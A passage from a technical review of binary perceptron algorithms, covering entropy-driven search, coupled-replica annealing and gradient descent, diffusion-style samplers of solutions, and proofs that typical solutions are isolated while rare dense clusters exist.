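| Entropy-driven, 0.3 | 370 | 4,700 |
| Entropy-driven, 0.6 | 1,400 | 53,000 |

These counts exaggerate the advantage, because the steps require very different amounts of computation. After a flip, annealing updates one weighted sum for each of the αN patterns. A single round of BP updates messages between αN patterns and N weights, which takes about N times as much work, and BP usually needs several rounds to converge.

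If each proposed flip takes ten rounds of BP, entropy-driven search at a density of 0.3 requires about 20 times as much work as annealing when there are 201 weights, but about a hundredth as much when there are 1,601. The two methods require equal work at roughly 950 weights. If the number of rounds does not grow with the number of weights, N, the total work for entropy-driven search grows as N^3.23 at a density of 0.3 and N^3.74 at 0.6.

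This is still polynomial growth, but reinforced BP solves the same problems with little more than N² operations, and Baldassi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is much slower. The method is mainly useful as an experiment, because it has a clear objective that the replica calculations also describe. The researchers expected it to work up to a density of about 0.75 but did not test this.

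The fits cover only problem sizes from 201 to 1,601, less than a factor of ten, so a power law that matches the data in this range may not hold for much larger problems.

### Random 4-SAT

Baldassi and colleagues also tested the method on random 4-SAT at a density of 8.0. For 500 to 10,000 variables, the number of steps grew as N^1.15. The computation for a round of BP grows in proportion to N here, instead of N², because each clause involves only four variables. But a density of 8.0 is well below 9.38, where the solutions split into many clusters and the problem becomes hard for most algorithms.

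Above a density of 9.38, BP often failed to converge. Without the fields that tie it to the reference, it should converge up to 9.547, but those fields disturb it even below that density. Baldassi and colleagues replaced the missing estimate of F with the average of F over many BP rounds. This usually led to a solution, but slowly.

A faster version flips many variables of the reference at once, choosing those whose values disagree with the BP magnetisations computed without the reference's own field. If F falls, the algorithm usually rejects the move, drops the variable with the weakest disagreement and tries again. In tests with 100 problems per density and size, this version solved some problems close to the density where solutions disappear. Scoping seemed far more important than allowing occasional decreases in F. BP often began to converge again once the reference approached a dense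 region.

The fast version is weaker evidence for the role of local entropy because it uses the magnetisations to choose which variables to flip, much as decimation and reinforced BP use them to set variables. Some of its success may therefore come from the magnetisations rather than from local entropy.

### Coupled copies in simulated annealing

Replicated annealing runs ordinary annealing, without BP, on several copies of the problem that attract each other, as in the robust ensemble. Each step picks a copy at random, chooses a weight to flip, favoring flips that bring the copies into agreement, and accepts or rejects the flip according to that copy's energy. Both β and the coupling γ rise during the run, and scoping here means drawing the copies together by raising γ.

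In their 2016 paper, Baldassi and colleagues compared three coupled copies with three independent ones, using the same program and problems. The coupling was the only difference in the search itself, so this experiment was better controlled than the comparison of entropy-driven search with annealing. They tested perceptrons at a density of 0.3, with ten pattern sets per size and up to 6,401 weights.

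The number of steps grew as N^1.7 with coupling and exponentially without it. The fitted curves differ by only about a factor of three at 1,601 weights. At 6,401 weights, the coupled copies needed about 400,000 steps, while the independent copies solved none of the problems in a reasonable time. Extrapolation suggests they would have needed about 3 billion. A committee machine with five units gave similar results at a density of 0.2.

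For each problem, Baldassi and colleagues tried many settings and kept the smallest number of steps. Coupling adds two parameters, so the grid for the coupled copies had 164 times as many combinations as the grid for the independent ones. This favoured the coupled copies by making a lucky run more likely. When the researchers instead chose the settings that worked best on average, the qualitative difference between coupled and independent copies remained.

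The later experiment also shows that the earlier comparison depended heavily on its version of annealing. At 1,601 weights, independent copies needed about 100,000 steps, compared with 7 billion before. The newer runs used an energy based on the number of flips needed to correct each pattern, with the best settings for each problem. Baldassi and colleagues had tried a similar energy in the earlier study and reported that it helped but did not change the overall result.

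By these fits, well-tuned ordinary annealing would do less total work than entropy-driven search at 1,601 weights, even if BP needed only one round per flip. This comparison leaves out the work of finding good settings. At moderate sizes, a better energy function can matter more than a preference for dense regions, so the evidence that this preference helps comes from how the running time grows with size.

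### Coupled copies in gradient descent

Gradient descent needs continuous variables, so Baldassi and colleagues gave each binary weight a hidden real number whose sign is the weight. The algorithm computes the gradient from the binary weights but applies it to the hidden numbers. In the coupled version, each copy's hidden number also receives a push proportional to

tanh(γ Σₐ Wᵃ) − W,

where the sum runs over the values of that weight in all the copies and W is its value in the copy being updated. Suppose that there are seven copies, γ is 1, and six of the copies have +1. The push on these six is almost zero, and the push on the remaining copy is close to +2. Small random batches of patterns provide the randomness that the coupled copies need to favour dense regions.

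Baldassi and colleagues trained the committee machine from the focusing BP tests, with at most 10,000 passes over the patterns. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent solved all ten test problems up to a density of about 0.3. Seven coupled copies solved all ten up to almost 0.6. At 0.6 they solved half of the problems, with an average error rate of 0.07%. Three copies with smaller batches did slightly worse than this, but still far better than ordinary gradient descent.

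Focusing BP, a quite different algorithm, reaches nearly the same limit in this network. But the tests used a single network size, and Baldassi and colleagues chose the coupling parameters separately for each density. In a smaller test on a perceptron with 1,601 weights, seven copies solved all ten problems at a density of 0.7.

### When coupling favours dense regions

The experiments with coupled copies come closest to testing cause and effect, because the researchers changed the coupling and measured the result. But coupling also lets one copy pull another out of a local minimum, which could help even if no region were unusually dense.

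Gripon and colleagues analysed what replicated annealing would eventually find if β rose slowly enough. They considered an idealised problem in which some solutions lie close together in one small region and many more are isolated. If there are e^(0.1N) solutions in the dense region and e^(0.3N) isolated ones, there are e^(0.1yN) ways to place y copies in the dense region and e^(0.3N) ways to place them all on the same isolated solution. With four or more copies, the dense region has more arrangements. The coupling must be strong enough to stop the copies from settling on different isolated solutions.

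If the coupling also grows without limit during the run, the preference for dense regions disappears, for the same reason as in an exact treatment of focusing BP at infinite γ. Gripon and colleagues point out that the original method seems to call for such growth. Baldassi's runs stop at the first solution and so do not reach this limit, which means any preference for dense regions must take effect while the coupling is still moderate.

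*Limits and performances of algorithms based on simulated annealing* (Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi, 2022) independently tested annealing with coupled copies, keeping the coupling between them fixed. The task was to recover a hidden colouring of a random graph, which used five colours and gave the two ends of every edge different colours. The hidden colouring is easier to find when each vertex has more edges. BP can find it once the average number of edges per vertex exceeds 16, but ordinary annealing needed about 18. At 17, ordinary annealing failed on all ten graphs with 100,000 vertices, two coupled copies succeeded on nine, and larger numbers of copies succeeded on all ten.

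Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi attribute the gain to the number of solutions near the hidden colouring. Ordinary annealing gets stuck in one of many competing groups of configurations, each with lower entropy than the group around the hidden colouring. Coupling the copies favours the group around the hidden colouring because more configurations are available to them there. In an earlier study, they applied the same method to finding the largest set of vertices with no edges between them, and coupling brought no great improvement. Their explanation is that the competing groups in that problem have similar entropies.

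The contrast supports the idea that coupling works by favouring dense regions. If it worked because the copies help each other out of local minima, the advantage should have appeared in both problems. However, the comparison covers only two problems, and they also differ in other ways.

The colouring experiments also show that results on small problems can be misleading. At 17 edges per vertex, ordinary annealing succeeded on every graph with 1,000 or 10,000 vertices but failed on every graph with 100,000. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi attributed this to the hidden colouring being easier to detect in smaller graphs. The perceptron experiments stopped at 6,401 weights, so they could have missed a similar change at larger sizes.

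### Random walks from the solutions of simple rules

Simple rules such as SBPI contain no coupling or estimate of local entropy, so researchers have to examine the solutions they find afterwards. In their first 2015 paper, Baldassi and colleagues started random walks from these solutions, flipping one weight at a time and moving only to other solutions. The walks reached distances proportional to N, which would be impossible from an isolated solution.

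The walks can also be used to count solutions. Suppose a solution at one distance has on average 100 neighbouring solutions one flip further out, and each of those has 20 neighbouring solutions one flip further in. The links between the two distances are the same whichever side they are counted from, so there must be five times as many solutions at the greater distance. Multiplying such ratios across successive distances showed that the number of solutions grows exponentially with N. The earlier BP estimates, which are not limited to single flips, were even higher.

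Unlike the BP counts, the walks show that single flips connect many of these solutions. But the published count was for a problem with only 1,001 weights, and Barbier's walks in the symmetric perceptron stayed closer to their starting points as the problem grew. Walks this long may therefore not be possible in much larger problems.

The walks show that dense regions accompany the success of simple rules, but not that they cause it. In SBPI, the step for barely correct outputs both prevents exponential running times and increases the margin, so the experiment does not show whether the density of solutions contributes to the speed.

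### Training with random binary weights

A method with a simpler objective also ends up in dense regions, without a schedule that forces it there. Baldassi, Gerace and colleagues (2017), in *On the role of synaptic stochasticity in training low-precision neural networks*, made each weight random, with a probability (1 + mᵢ)/2 of being +1. Training adjusts the magnetisations mᵢ to make the correct outputs as likely as possible. For large N, the quantity to maximise is

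L(m) = Σ ln Φ[ Σᵢ mᵢξᵢ / √(Σᵢ(1 − mᵢ²)) ],

where the outer sum runs over the patterns, ξᵢ is input i of a pattern multiplied by its label, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The magnetisations are continuous, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust them. Their signs give the candidate solution.

This objective favours solutions with a margin. Suppose every magnetisation is +0.9 or −0.9, so each random weight has a 5% chance of differing from the sign of its magnetisation. If those signs give a pattern a weighted sum of only 1, the random weights classify it correctly about half the time in a large network. This rises to about 85% for a sum of 0.5√N and about 98% for a sum of √N. A configuration therefore scores well if most configurations around it also classify the patterns correctly.

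The magnetisations start close to zero and move towards +1 or −1 during training, so the random weights vary less and less. This is similar to scoping, which narrows the region that a search considers, but nobody has to set the rate. Tests with 1,001 weights (1,000 pattern sets per density) and 10,001 weights (100 pattern sets per density) gave an algorithmic capacity of about 0.63.

Baldassi and colleagues used the replica method at a density of 0.55 to find out where the solutions lie. They fixed the average squared magnetisation at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and counted solutions around the signs of a typical set of magnetisations. The distance to the nearest solutions shrank as this average rose and reached zero at 0.9, where exponentially many solutions lay at every small distance. When they instead took the signs of a typical perceptron solution with continuous weights, they found no solutions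 nearby.

The calculation describes typical magnetisations with a high likelihood, but gradient descent may find different ones. Baldassi and colleagues therefore ran gradient descent on networks with 1,001 weights, fixing the average squared magnetisation at one value after another, and used belief propagation to count the nearby solutions. The average over 100 pattern sets was close to the calculated result.

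Training reaches dense regions without explicitly counting solutions, but its objective indirectly favours such regions by rewarding configurations that tolerate random changes to their weights. It stops working at about 0.63, well below the change in local entropy near 0.77, so a method can favour dense regions and still fail to find them where the calculations predict they exist.

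## Sampling solutions uniformly or from flat regions

Most of the algorithms described so far stop at the first solution they find, whichever it is. A sampler must also return each solution with a prescribed probability. In the earlier five-bit problem, a program that always returns 00000 succeeds on every run, but a uniform sampler must return all 16 solutions equally often. A sampler that favours flat regions must return 00000 more often than the isolated strings, in fixed proportions.

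In a large binary perceptron, nearly all solutions are isolated, so a uniform sampler has to return an isolated solution almost every time. If efficient algorithms can reach only dense regions, they should fail at uniform sampling even at constraint densities where they easily find solutions. They might still be able to sample from a distribution that favours dense regions.

### Why stable algorithms cannot sample uniformly

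In *Hardness of sampling solutions from the Symmetric Binary Perceptron*, El Alaoui and Gamarnik (2024) proved that two classes of algorithms cannot sample uniformly from the solutions of the symmetric perceptron, even approximately, at any density below capacity. Their standard for approximate sampling is lenient, requiring only that a sampler's outputs can be paired with uniformly drawn solutions so that the two differ, on average, in a vanishing fraction of the weights.

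The first class consists of stable algorithms, whose outputs barely change when a little noise is added to the patterns. Many methods that repeat a smooth update a fixed number of times are stable. Methods that set the weights one by one from estimated probabilities are also stable if the estimates change smoothly with the patterns.

The proof compares a problem with a slightly noisy version of itself. Each input g becomes tg + σg′, where g′ is a fresh random input, t is just below 1, and σ = √(1 − t²) is the size of the noise. Let x be a typical solution of the original problem.

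1. The noise shifts each weighted sum, divided by √N, by about σ. Sums that were this close to a bound may cross it, so each pattern fails with a probability proportional to σ. The chance that x still satisfies all αN patterns is about e^(−cασN), where c is a positive constant. This vanishes unless the noise is extremely small.
2. Because x is isolated, the original problem has no other solution within some distance δN of it. The noise makes it no more likely that a configuration near x satisfies all the patterns, so the noisy problem has no solutions there either.
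3. The noisy problem therefore has no solution at all within δN of x. This holds for almost every x, so however one pairs the old solutions with the new ones, almost all pairs differ in more than δN weights.

For example, with κ = 1, 10,000 weights, 5,000 patterns and 1% noise (σ = 0.01), x no longer satisfies about 14 patterns on average, and the probability that it remains a solution is less than one in a million. Another solution might be available nearby if x is in a dense region, but not if x is isolated, which is how isolation leads to instability.

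El Alaoui and Gamarnik call this instability *transport disorder chaos*. If an algorithm sampled almost uniformly from both problems, its outputs would have to move as far as the solutions do. A stable algorithm's outputs hardly move, so their distribution must be far from uniform.

The second class consists of Boolean circuits. The theorem covers circuits of polynomial size whose depth is at most a small constant times log N / log log N, and circuits of fixed depth with up to exp(N^β) gates, for a small β. The output of such a circuit is close to a low-degree polynomial in its inputs, so randomly replacing a small share of the inputs changes the output very little.

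Stable algorithms do find solutions at low densities, even though they fail to sample them uniformly. El Alaoui and Gamarnik infer that the solutions these algorithms find must be highly atypical. The theorem shows only that the algorithms' output distribution is far from uniform, which leaves open whether an algorithm could find isolated solutions of some special kind. Gong, Huang and colleagues took up that question in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026).

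### An unstable problem that is easy to sample

El Alaoui and Gamarnik believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can sample these solutions uniformly. Ma and Schramm (2025) showed in *Polynomial-time sampling despite disorder chaos* that instability alone does not imply this. Their counterexample is the task of sampling uniformly from the independent sets of a random graph in which each pair of vertices has an edge with probability 1/2. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edges between them.

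In a graph with n vertices, a typical independent set has about log₂ n members. After even a small fraction of the edges is redrawn, a set sampled before the change and one sampled after it share at most about log log n members, so the distribution moves almost as far as it can. Yet a simple random process samples approximately from this distribution in polynomial time. The process starts with the empty set and repeatedly picks a vertex, adding or removing it at random as long as the set stays independent.

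The argument does not apply to this process because the process is not stable. Ma and Schramm point out that gradient methods and diffusion-like samplers can also lose stability when the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. The perceptron theorem is therefore strong evidence about algorithms proven to be stable, but weaker evidence about long iterative runs.

However, the counterexample does not suggest a method for the perceptron. A random walk that moves only between solutions cannot get from one isolated solution to another. Simulated annealing can pass through configurations with errors, but El Alaoui and Gamarnik expect it to take exponentially long to reach the uniform distribution, though they leave this as an open question.

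### How stochastic localisation works

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, turn noise into a sample in many small steps. They usually learn from examples how to remove the noise. *Stochastic localisation* is a closely related process for cases where a formula gives the relative probability of each configuration. Straziota, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025), in *Generative diffusion for perceptron problems*, applied it to perceptrons as follows:

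1. Start with a field h of zero on every weight.
2. Multiply the probability of each configuration w by exp(h·w), and compute the mean m of every weight under the new distribution.
3. Add m Δt to the fields, plus random noise with variance Δt, and return to step 2.

The fields eventually become so strong that only one configuration has a noticeable probability. If the means are exact and the steps are very small, this configuration is a fair sample from the original distribution.

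In the earlier three-weight problem, the solutions are ++− and +−+, and the means start at 1, 0 and 0. Suppose the noise soon produces fields of 0.3 on w₂ and −0.1 on w₃. The solution ++− then has a probability of 69%, and the means of w₂ and w₃ become 0.38 and −0.38. The next steps tend to push these two weights further apart, so they end up with opposite values, as in both solutions. Over many runs, each solution appears half the time.

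Reinforced belief propagation also strengthens the fields in the direction of the current magnetisations. But it adds no noise and its fields grow on a different schedule, so there is no known formula for how often it returns each solution.

At time t, the fields have the same distribution as tw* + √t g, where w* is a hidden sample from the target distribution and g is random noise. Computing m therefore means estimating w* from a noisy observation that becomes clearer as t grows. Straziota and colleagues estimated w* with approximate message passing, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm does better.

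### One peak for spherical weights, two for binary weights

Straziota and colleagues used the replica method to predict when the estimates would be correct. For each time t, they calculated a *free entropy* for every possible overlap q with w*. This is roughly the logarithm of the total probability mass of configurations with that overlap, divided by the number of weights. Its highest peak is at the true overlap.

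Approximate message passing starts without information about w*, so it finds the peak with the lowest overlap. If there is only ever one peak, the algorithm follows it smoothly to q = 1 and the sampler works. But if a higher peak appears at a larger overlap while the first still exists, the algorithm stays at the first and computes the wrong means.

For continuous weights of fixed total length and a negative required margin, there is only one peak over a wide range of densities. Uniform sampling then works in most of the region where replica symmetry holds. It can fail at higher densities. For example, with a margin of −2.5 and 278 patterns per weight, a second peak appears and overtakes the first.

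Straziota and colleagues tested the sampler on perceptrons with 1,001 weights, a margin of −2.1 and densities of 5, 20 and 80. The weighted sums followed the distribution calculated for uniformly drawn solutions. This is consistent with uniform sampling, but it checks only one property of the samples.

With binary weights, the uniform distribution has a second peak at q = 1 at every positive density and every time after the start. Close to this point, at q = 1 − ε, the slope of the free entropy is approximately

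½ ln ε + αC/√ε,

where C is positive and stays bounded as ε shrinks. With α = 0.5, C = 1 and ε = 0.001, the terms are −3.5 and +15.8, so the curve rises towards q = 1. This is the same competition that makes typical solutions isolated in Huang and Kabashima's formula. The peak at q = 1 is the hidden solution by itself. It eventually becomes the highest peak, but message passing is still at the other one, where its estimates average over many different solutions.

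### Weighting solutions by their margins

Straziota and colleagues then looked for a distribution over solutions without the second peak. They multiplied the probability of each solution by a factor exp(−U(s)/T) for every pattern, where s is the pattern's weighted sum divided by √N. U decreases as s increases, so solutions with larger margins become more likely.

An earlier version of the work, *Sampling through algorithmic diffusion in non-convex perceptron problems* (2025), tried a cross-entropy function, a common training loss. It failed whenever every pattern had to be correct. The later calculation explains this failure by showing that the peak at q = 1 remains unless U becomes infinite as s approaches zero, where cross-entropy stays finite.

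The function U(s) = −ln s meets this condition. With T = 0.5, each pattern multiplies the probability of a solution by s², so a sum of 0.1√N contributes a factor one hundredth as large as a sum of √N does. The positive term in the slope then shrinks in proportion to √ε instead of growing as 1/√ε. The free entropy decreases as q approaches 1, and the permanent peak disappears.

The calculation predicts that this distribution can be sampled up to a density of about 0.65. The best solvers find solutions up to about 0.75, but there is no known formula for the probability of each solution. In a test with 5,000 weights and a density of 0.3, the weighted sums again matched the prediction. The limit of 0.65 is less certain because success rates depended strongly on problem size, and replica symmetry breaking might lower the limit slightly.

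This sampler favours solutions with large margins and does not count their neighbours. Having a large margin and having many neighbours are closely related, since the 2023 calculations found exponentially many solutions around any reference solution with extra margin. The result therefore supports the view that isolation blocks sampling, because the obstacle disappears when solutions with sums near zero are given no weight.

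Approximate message passing often fails to converge on structured data, so Straziota and colleagues also built a Monte Carlo version. The logarithm is undefined for misclassified patterns, so they used

U(s) = (1 − s^τ)/τ for s > 0, and (1 − s)/τ for s ≤ 0.

At τ = 1, this is a straight line that rewards larger sums. As τ falls to zero, it approaches −ln s for correct patterns and becomes infinite for incorrect ones.

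They lowered τ from 1 to 0 over 100 sweeps through the weights and compared the method with ordinary annealing, which penalised only misclassified patterns. Ordinary annealing soon failed as the problems grew from 64 to 1,024 weights, while the new method still worked well with 8,192. When the number of sweeps equalled the number of weights, the new method solved problems up to a density of about 0.55, but ordinary annealing still failed on large ones.

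The comparison shows that rewarding margins helps a search even without coupled copies or belief propagation. The short runs may not have produced fair samples, because fair sampling requires τ to fall slowly enough for the search to keep up with the changing distribution.

### The Entropic Discrete Langevin Proposal

*Entropy-Guided Sampling of Flat Modes in Discrete Spaces* (Mohanty, Bhattacharya and Zhang, 2025) introduced a sampler that uses local entropy and is not specific to perceptrons. It extends the Discrete Langevin Proposal, which uses a single gradient to update all the variables at once. The target distribution gives each discrete state x a probability proportional to exp U(x), so a larger U means a more likely state.

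The new method adds a continuous companion z, with one real number for each variable, and samples from the joint distribution

p(x,z) ∝ exp[ U(x) − |x − z|²/(2η) ].

A small η ties the two together tightly. As η becomes very large, the method turns back into the original one.

At each step, variable i takes the new value x′ᵢ with a probability proportional to

exp[ ½gᵢ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ) − (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/(2a) ], where g = ∇U(x) + (z − x)/η.

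The first term favours changes that raise U or bring x closer to its companion, while the second discourages changes when the step size a is small. The companion moves towards x, with some noise:

z′ = z + (b/2η)(x − z) + √b × noise,

where b is its own step size. Suppose that a variable is 0, its gradient is 1, its companion is at 0.8, and a and η are both 0.5. The variable changes to 1 with a probability of 57%, compared with 38% without the companion.

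Adding up the joint distribution over all states x shows what the companion does. The probability of z is proportional to

Σₓ exp[ U(x) − |x − z|²/(2η) ],

and the logarithm of this sum is a local entropy. The companion therefore spends most of its time near groups of likely states and pulls x towards them. The algorithm never calculates the local entropy, whereas Entropy-driven Monte Carlo estimates it at every proposed flip.

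### Whether the target distribution changes

Mohanty and colleagues keep only the samples of x, whose long-run distribution is exactly the original target. This is because integrating the joint distribution over the companion variable z multiplies exp U(x) by the same constant for every x. If U gave all perceptron solutions equal probability and excluded everything else, exact sampling would still return isolated solutions almost every time.

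In the robust ensemble with y = 1, the single copy attached to the reference has the same distribution as a copy on its own. The preference for dense regions appears only with two or more copies. With one copy, the reference can influence which states a short run visits first, but a lasting preference for flat regions would be a sampling error.

The corrected version of the method accepts or rejects each move by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, so in the long run it samples from the exact joint distribution. The uncorrected version accepts every move, which introduces a small bias that disappears as the step sizes go to zero.

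Mohanty and colleagues proved that the corrected version converges at a geometric rate. After k steps, the distance between its distribution and the joint distribution is at most (1 − r)^k for some positive r. The proof requires U to extend to a smooth, strongly concave function of continuous variables whose gradient changes at a rate of at most M, and the step size a must be below 2/M. It also requires the companion to stay within a bounded region, which is not guaranteed because the algorithm adds random noise.

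For d variables with values 0 and 1, r is at most e^(−0.75Md). With 100 variables and M = 1, the guarantee would require about 10^32 steps, so it does not explain good performance in runs of practical length. The proof for the uncorrected version does not need concavity, but the bound has a second term for the bias, which more steps do not reduce.

### Experiments on flat modes

The first test used a distribution over four bits with both sharp and flat modes. A sharp mode, such as 0010, is much more likely than its neighbours, while a flat mode, such as 0100, has neighbours of similar probability. In four chains of 1,000 steps, the entropic samplers strongly favoured the flat modes, while the original versions leaned towards the sharp ones. Mohanty and colleagues report that the entropic samples still matched the target well. But both kinds of sampler have the same target, so any difference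 between them comes from the short runs or from bias in the uncorrected versions.

The second test ran each sampler for 10,000 steps on a travelling-salesman problem with eight cities. The entropic samplers found routes that varied less in length than those of the original samplers. Among the corrected versions, the entropic sampler's routes also stayed closer to its best route than the original sampler's did to its own, while the two uncorrected versions were similar. Eight cities can be visited in only 40,320 orders, so a computer could check them all.

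For the third test, Mohanty and colleagues drew 5,000 images of handwritten digits from a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network that assigns a probability to every binary image. They trained five autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct images, on each sampler's output and tested them on real digits. On clean images, the corrected entropic sampler gave the lowest mean squared error, 0.0251, compared with 0.0253 for the Hamming ball sampler, another baseline, and 0.0256 for the corrected original sampler. The standard deviations were about 0.0005. On a measure of structural similarity, the uncorrected entropic sampler did slightly worse than its original counterpart on clean images, 0.508 against 0.511.

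The last experiment sampled the weights of binary neural networks with 500 hidden units on four regression data sets. The table gives the average root-mean-square error on test data.

| Sampler | COMPAS | News | Adult | Blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs | 0.4752 | 0.1008 | 0.4784 | 0.4442 |
| Gibbs with gradients | 0.4756 | 0.0996 | 0.4432 | 0.3728 |
| Original, uncorrected | 0.4789 | 0.0923 | 0.3895 | 0.3236 |
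| Entropic, uncorrected | 0.4778 | 0.0918 | 0.3889 | 0.3218 |
| Original, corrected | 0.4773 | 0.0916 | 0.3872 | 0.3213 |
| Entropic, corrected | 0.4768 | 0.0915 | 0.3861 | 0.3211 |

The entropic version has a lower error than the original in all eight comparisons. However, every gain is less than a third of the standard deviation, so the evidence for an improvement is weak. The original method already had the much larger advantage over Gibbs sampling on three of the data sets.

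Mohanty and colleagues left focusing belief propagation out of these comparisons. It converges to a single configuration, so each new sample requires a fresh run, and it cannot enforce the rules of the travelling-salesman problem. In a preliminary trial on the Boltzmann machine, it produced images that looked like noise. Mohanty and colleagues also did not test the new sampler on random perceptron problems, where they could have calculated local entropy to check whether it reaches dense regions.

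## Proofs that most solutions are isolated and that rare large clusters exist

The argument for dense regions starts from replica calculations in which almost all solutions of a binary perceptron are isolated and a tiny minority are not. Mathematicians have now proved that almost all solutions are isolated at every constraint density. They have also proved that large clusters exist, but the clusters are very wide only at very low densities. Both lines of work grew out of efforts to prove the value of the perceptron's capacity.

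### Proved capacities

In *Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons*, Aubin, Perkins and Zdeborová (2019) derived the capacity of the symmetric perceptron by counting single solutions and pairs of solutions. The capacity is −ln 2 / ln P(κ), where P(κ) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies between −κ and κ. For κ = 1, it is about 1.82. The expected number of solutions is 2^N P(κ)^(αN), which tends to zero when α exceeds the capacity, so a typical pattern set then has no solutions.

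Below that density the expected number of solutions is enormous, but a few exceptional pattern sets could account for all of it. Counting pairs of solutions tests for this. If Z is the number of solutions, the probability that at least one exists is no smaller than the square of the average of Z, divided by the average of Z². In the symmetric model, most pairs of configurations are about N/2 flips apart and satisfy the patterns almost independently, so this ratio stays above a positive constant. This shows that solutions exist with some positive probability, but not that they almost always exist. The argument also relied on an unproved assumption about the shape of an explicit function.

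Two papers from February 2021 closed the gap. Perkins and Xu (2021), in *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron*, kept the assumption and showed that ln Z differs from its predicted value by at most order ln N. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron*, proved the assumption and found the exact distribution of Z divided by its average, which is lognormal. With κ = 1 and a density of 1, their formula implies that about two thirds of pattern sets have between 0.70 and 1.30 times the average number of solutions.

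The same counting fails for the ordinary perceptron, whose solutions all lean towards the average of the patterns. This lean varies in strength and direction between pattern sets, so exceptional sets dominate both averages. *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* avoids this by estimating the centre of the solutions with approximate message passing, then counting only solutions in a prescribed position relative to that centre. This restricted count is enough for a lower bound, which only requires showing that some solutions exist.

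Because an upper bound has to cover every solution, Huang studied pattern sets built around a centre chosen in advance, and showed that any event sufficiently unlikely in those sets is also unlikely in ordinary ones. His count then depends on a function of two variables, and the bound holds if that function is never positive.

Shmalo verified this condition and the corresponding one for the lower bound with interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors so that each computed inequality is rigorous. Huang's function is defined on an infinite plane, so Shmalo first changed coordinates to map the plane to a bounded region. The function equals zero at its maximum, where numerical bounds cannot settle its sign, so near that point he bounded its curvature instead. The capacity lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600 for both ±1 and normally distributed inputs. The result applies only when the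 required margin is zero.

Nakajima (2025), in *Uniqueness of RS Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron*, proved that at zero margin the replica equations behind the value 0.833 have exactly one solution at every density below 4/π (about 1.27). This analytic proof replaced another numerical step.

### Why typical solutions have no close neighbours

In a typical solution, about √N patterns have weighted sums within a few units of the limit. Flipping one weight violates each of these patterns with a probability that does not shrink as N grows, so the chance that they all stay satisfied is about e^(−c√N), where c is a positive constant. Even with N weights to choose from, the expected number of single flips that give another solution therefore tends to zero as N grows.

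Flipping k weights changes the sums by about √k, which puts about √(Nk) patterns at risk. The chance that the result is still a solution is about e^(−c√(Nk)). The number of ways to choose the k weights is at most e^(k ln(eN/k)). Dividing the second exponent by the first gives

√(k/N) ln(eN/k) / c,

which goes to zero with k/N. Up to some fixed fraction of N, the survival probability therefore falls faster than the number of candidates rises. This is the competition that Huang and Kabashima found with the replica method.

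The table applies the argument to a symmetric perceptron with 10,000 weights, 5,000 patterns and κ = 1.

| Weights flipped | Number of candidates | Chance that each is a solution | Expected number of solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e^9 | e^−28 | e^−19 |
| 10 | e^77 | e^−90 | e^−13 |
| 100 | e^557 | e^−291 | e^266 |

The expected number first exceeds one at about 15 flips. Perkins and Xu give an equation for this distance in the limit of large N. For κ = 1, the distance is about 0.14% of the weights at a density of 0.5 and 1.1% at a density of 1. It approaches 50% at capacity, where the nearest other solution is about as far away as a random configuration.

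### Planting a solution in the symmetric model

The calculation in the table uses the planted model, which fixes a solution before drawing the patterns. The isolation claim is about a solution chosen at random from all that exist after the patterns are drawn. Planting multiplies the probability of each pattern set by its number of solutions, Z, divided by the average of Z, so it favours sets with many solutions. The two orders give nearly the same statistics only if Z is usually close to its average.

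Perkins and Xu proved that most solutions are isolated in the symmetric model. They added patterns one at a time and showed that ln Z stays near its predicted value, so Z differs from its average by at most a factor that is a power of N. The chance that a planted solution has a close neighbour falls faster than any power of N, so most solutions in the original model are isolated too.

Abbe and colleagues proved a stronger link between the two models. If an event's probability tends to zero in one, it also tends to zero in the other. Each pattern creates a slight correlation between every pair of weights. They multiplied pattern entries around closed loops of weights and patterns, and showed that a weighted sum of these products accounts for nearly all the variation in ln Z. The loop terms are approximately normal, so Z is approximately lognormal.

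Neither argument works for the ordinary perceptron. At every density, Z is expected to be exponentially smaller than its average. Planted pattern sets are also easy to recognise, because every pattern in them leans towards the solution. This makes their vector sum longer than usual, by about 15% at a density of 0.5. Isolation therefore remained unproved for the model in which physicists had first predicted it.

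### A Poisson number of patterns

Gong and Li (2026) settled the question that October in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*. They proved that at every positive density, with probability at least 1 − e^(−c√N), all but a fraction e^(−c√N) of the solutions have no other solution within δN flips. The positive constants c and δ depend on the density and the type of constraint. The theorem covers both kinds of perceptron, every required margin, and any independent inputs with mean zero and variance one. It does not use the capacity.

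The proof starts from the average fraction of solutions that have a close neighbour. This is at most a sum, over all pairs of nearby configurations σ and τ, of the average of 1/Z over pattern sets that both satisfy, with all other sets contributing zero. The difficulty is that Z depends on the same patterns that determine whether σ and τ are solutions. Gong and Li separate the two as follows:

1. They let the number of patterns vary randomly, following a Poisson distribution with mean αN. They then sort the patterns into types according to the set of configurations that each one permits. With a fixed total, many patterns of one type would leave fewer for the others. With a Poisson total, the number of patterns of each type is independent of all the others.
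2. The configuration σ is a solution exactly when no pattern of a type that excludes σ occurs. Knowing this gives no information about the types that permit σ, so their numbers remain independent.
3. An extra pattern can only remove solutions. It can therefore turn τ from a solution into a non-solution but never the reverse, and it can only increase 1/Z.
4. The FKG inequality states that when one function of independent variables can only rise and another can only fall as the variables increase, the average of their product is at most the product of their averages. The average for each pair is therefore at most the chance that τ is a solution when σ is, multiplied by the average of 1/Z over pattern sets that σ satisfies.
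5. Swapping σ and τ gives a second bound, and combining the two gives a factor e^(−αNΔ/2), where Δ is the probability that one random pattern permits exactly one of the two configurations. The averages of 1/Z that remain add up to at most 1 over all σ, because each pattern set with Z solutions contributes 1/Z exactly Z times.

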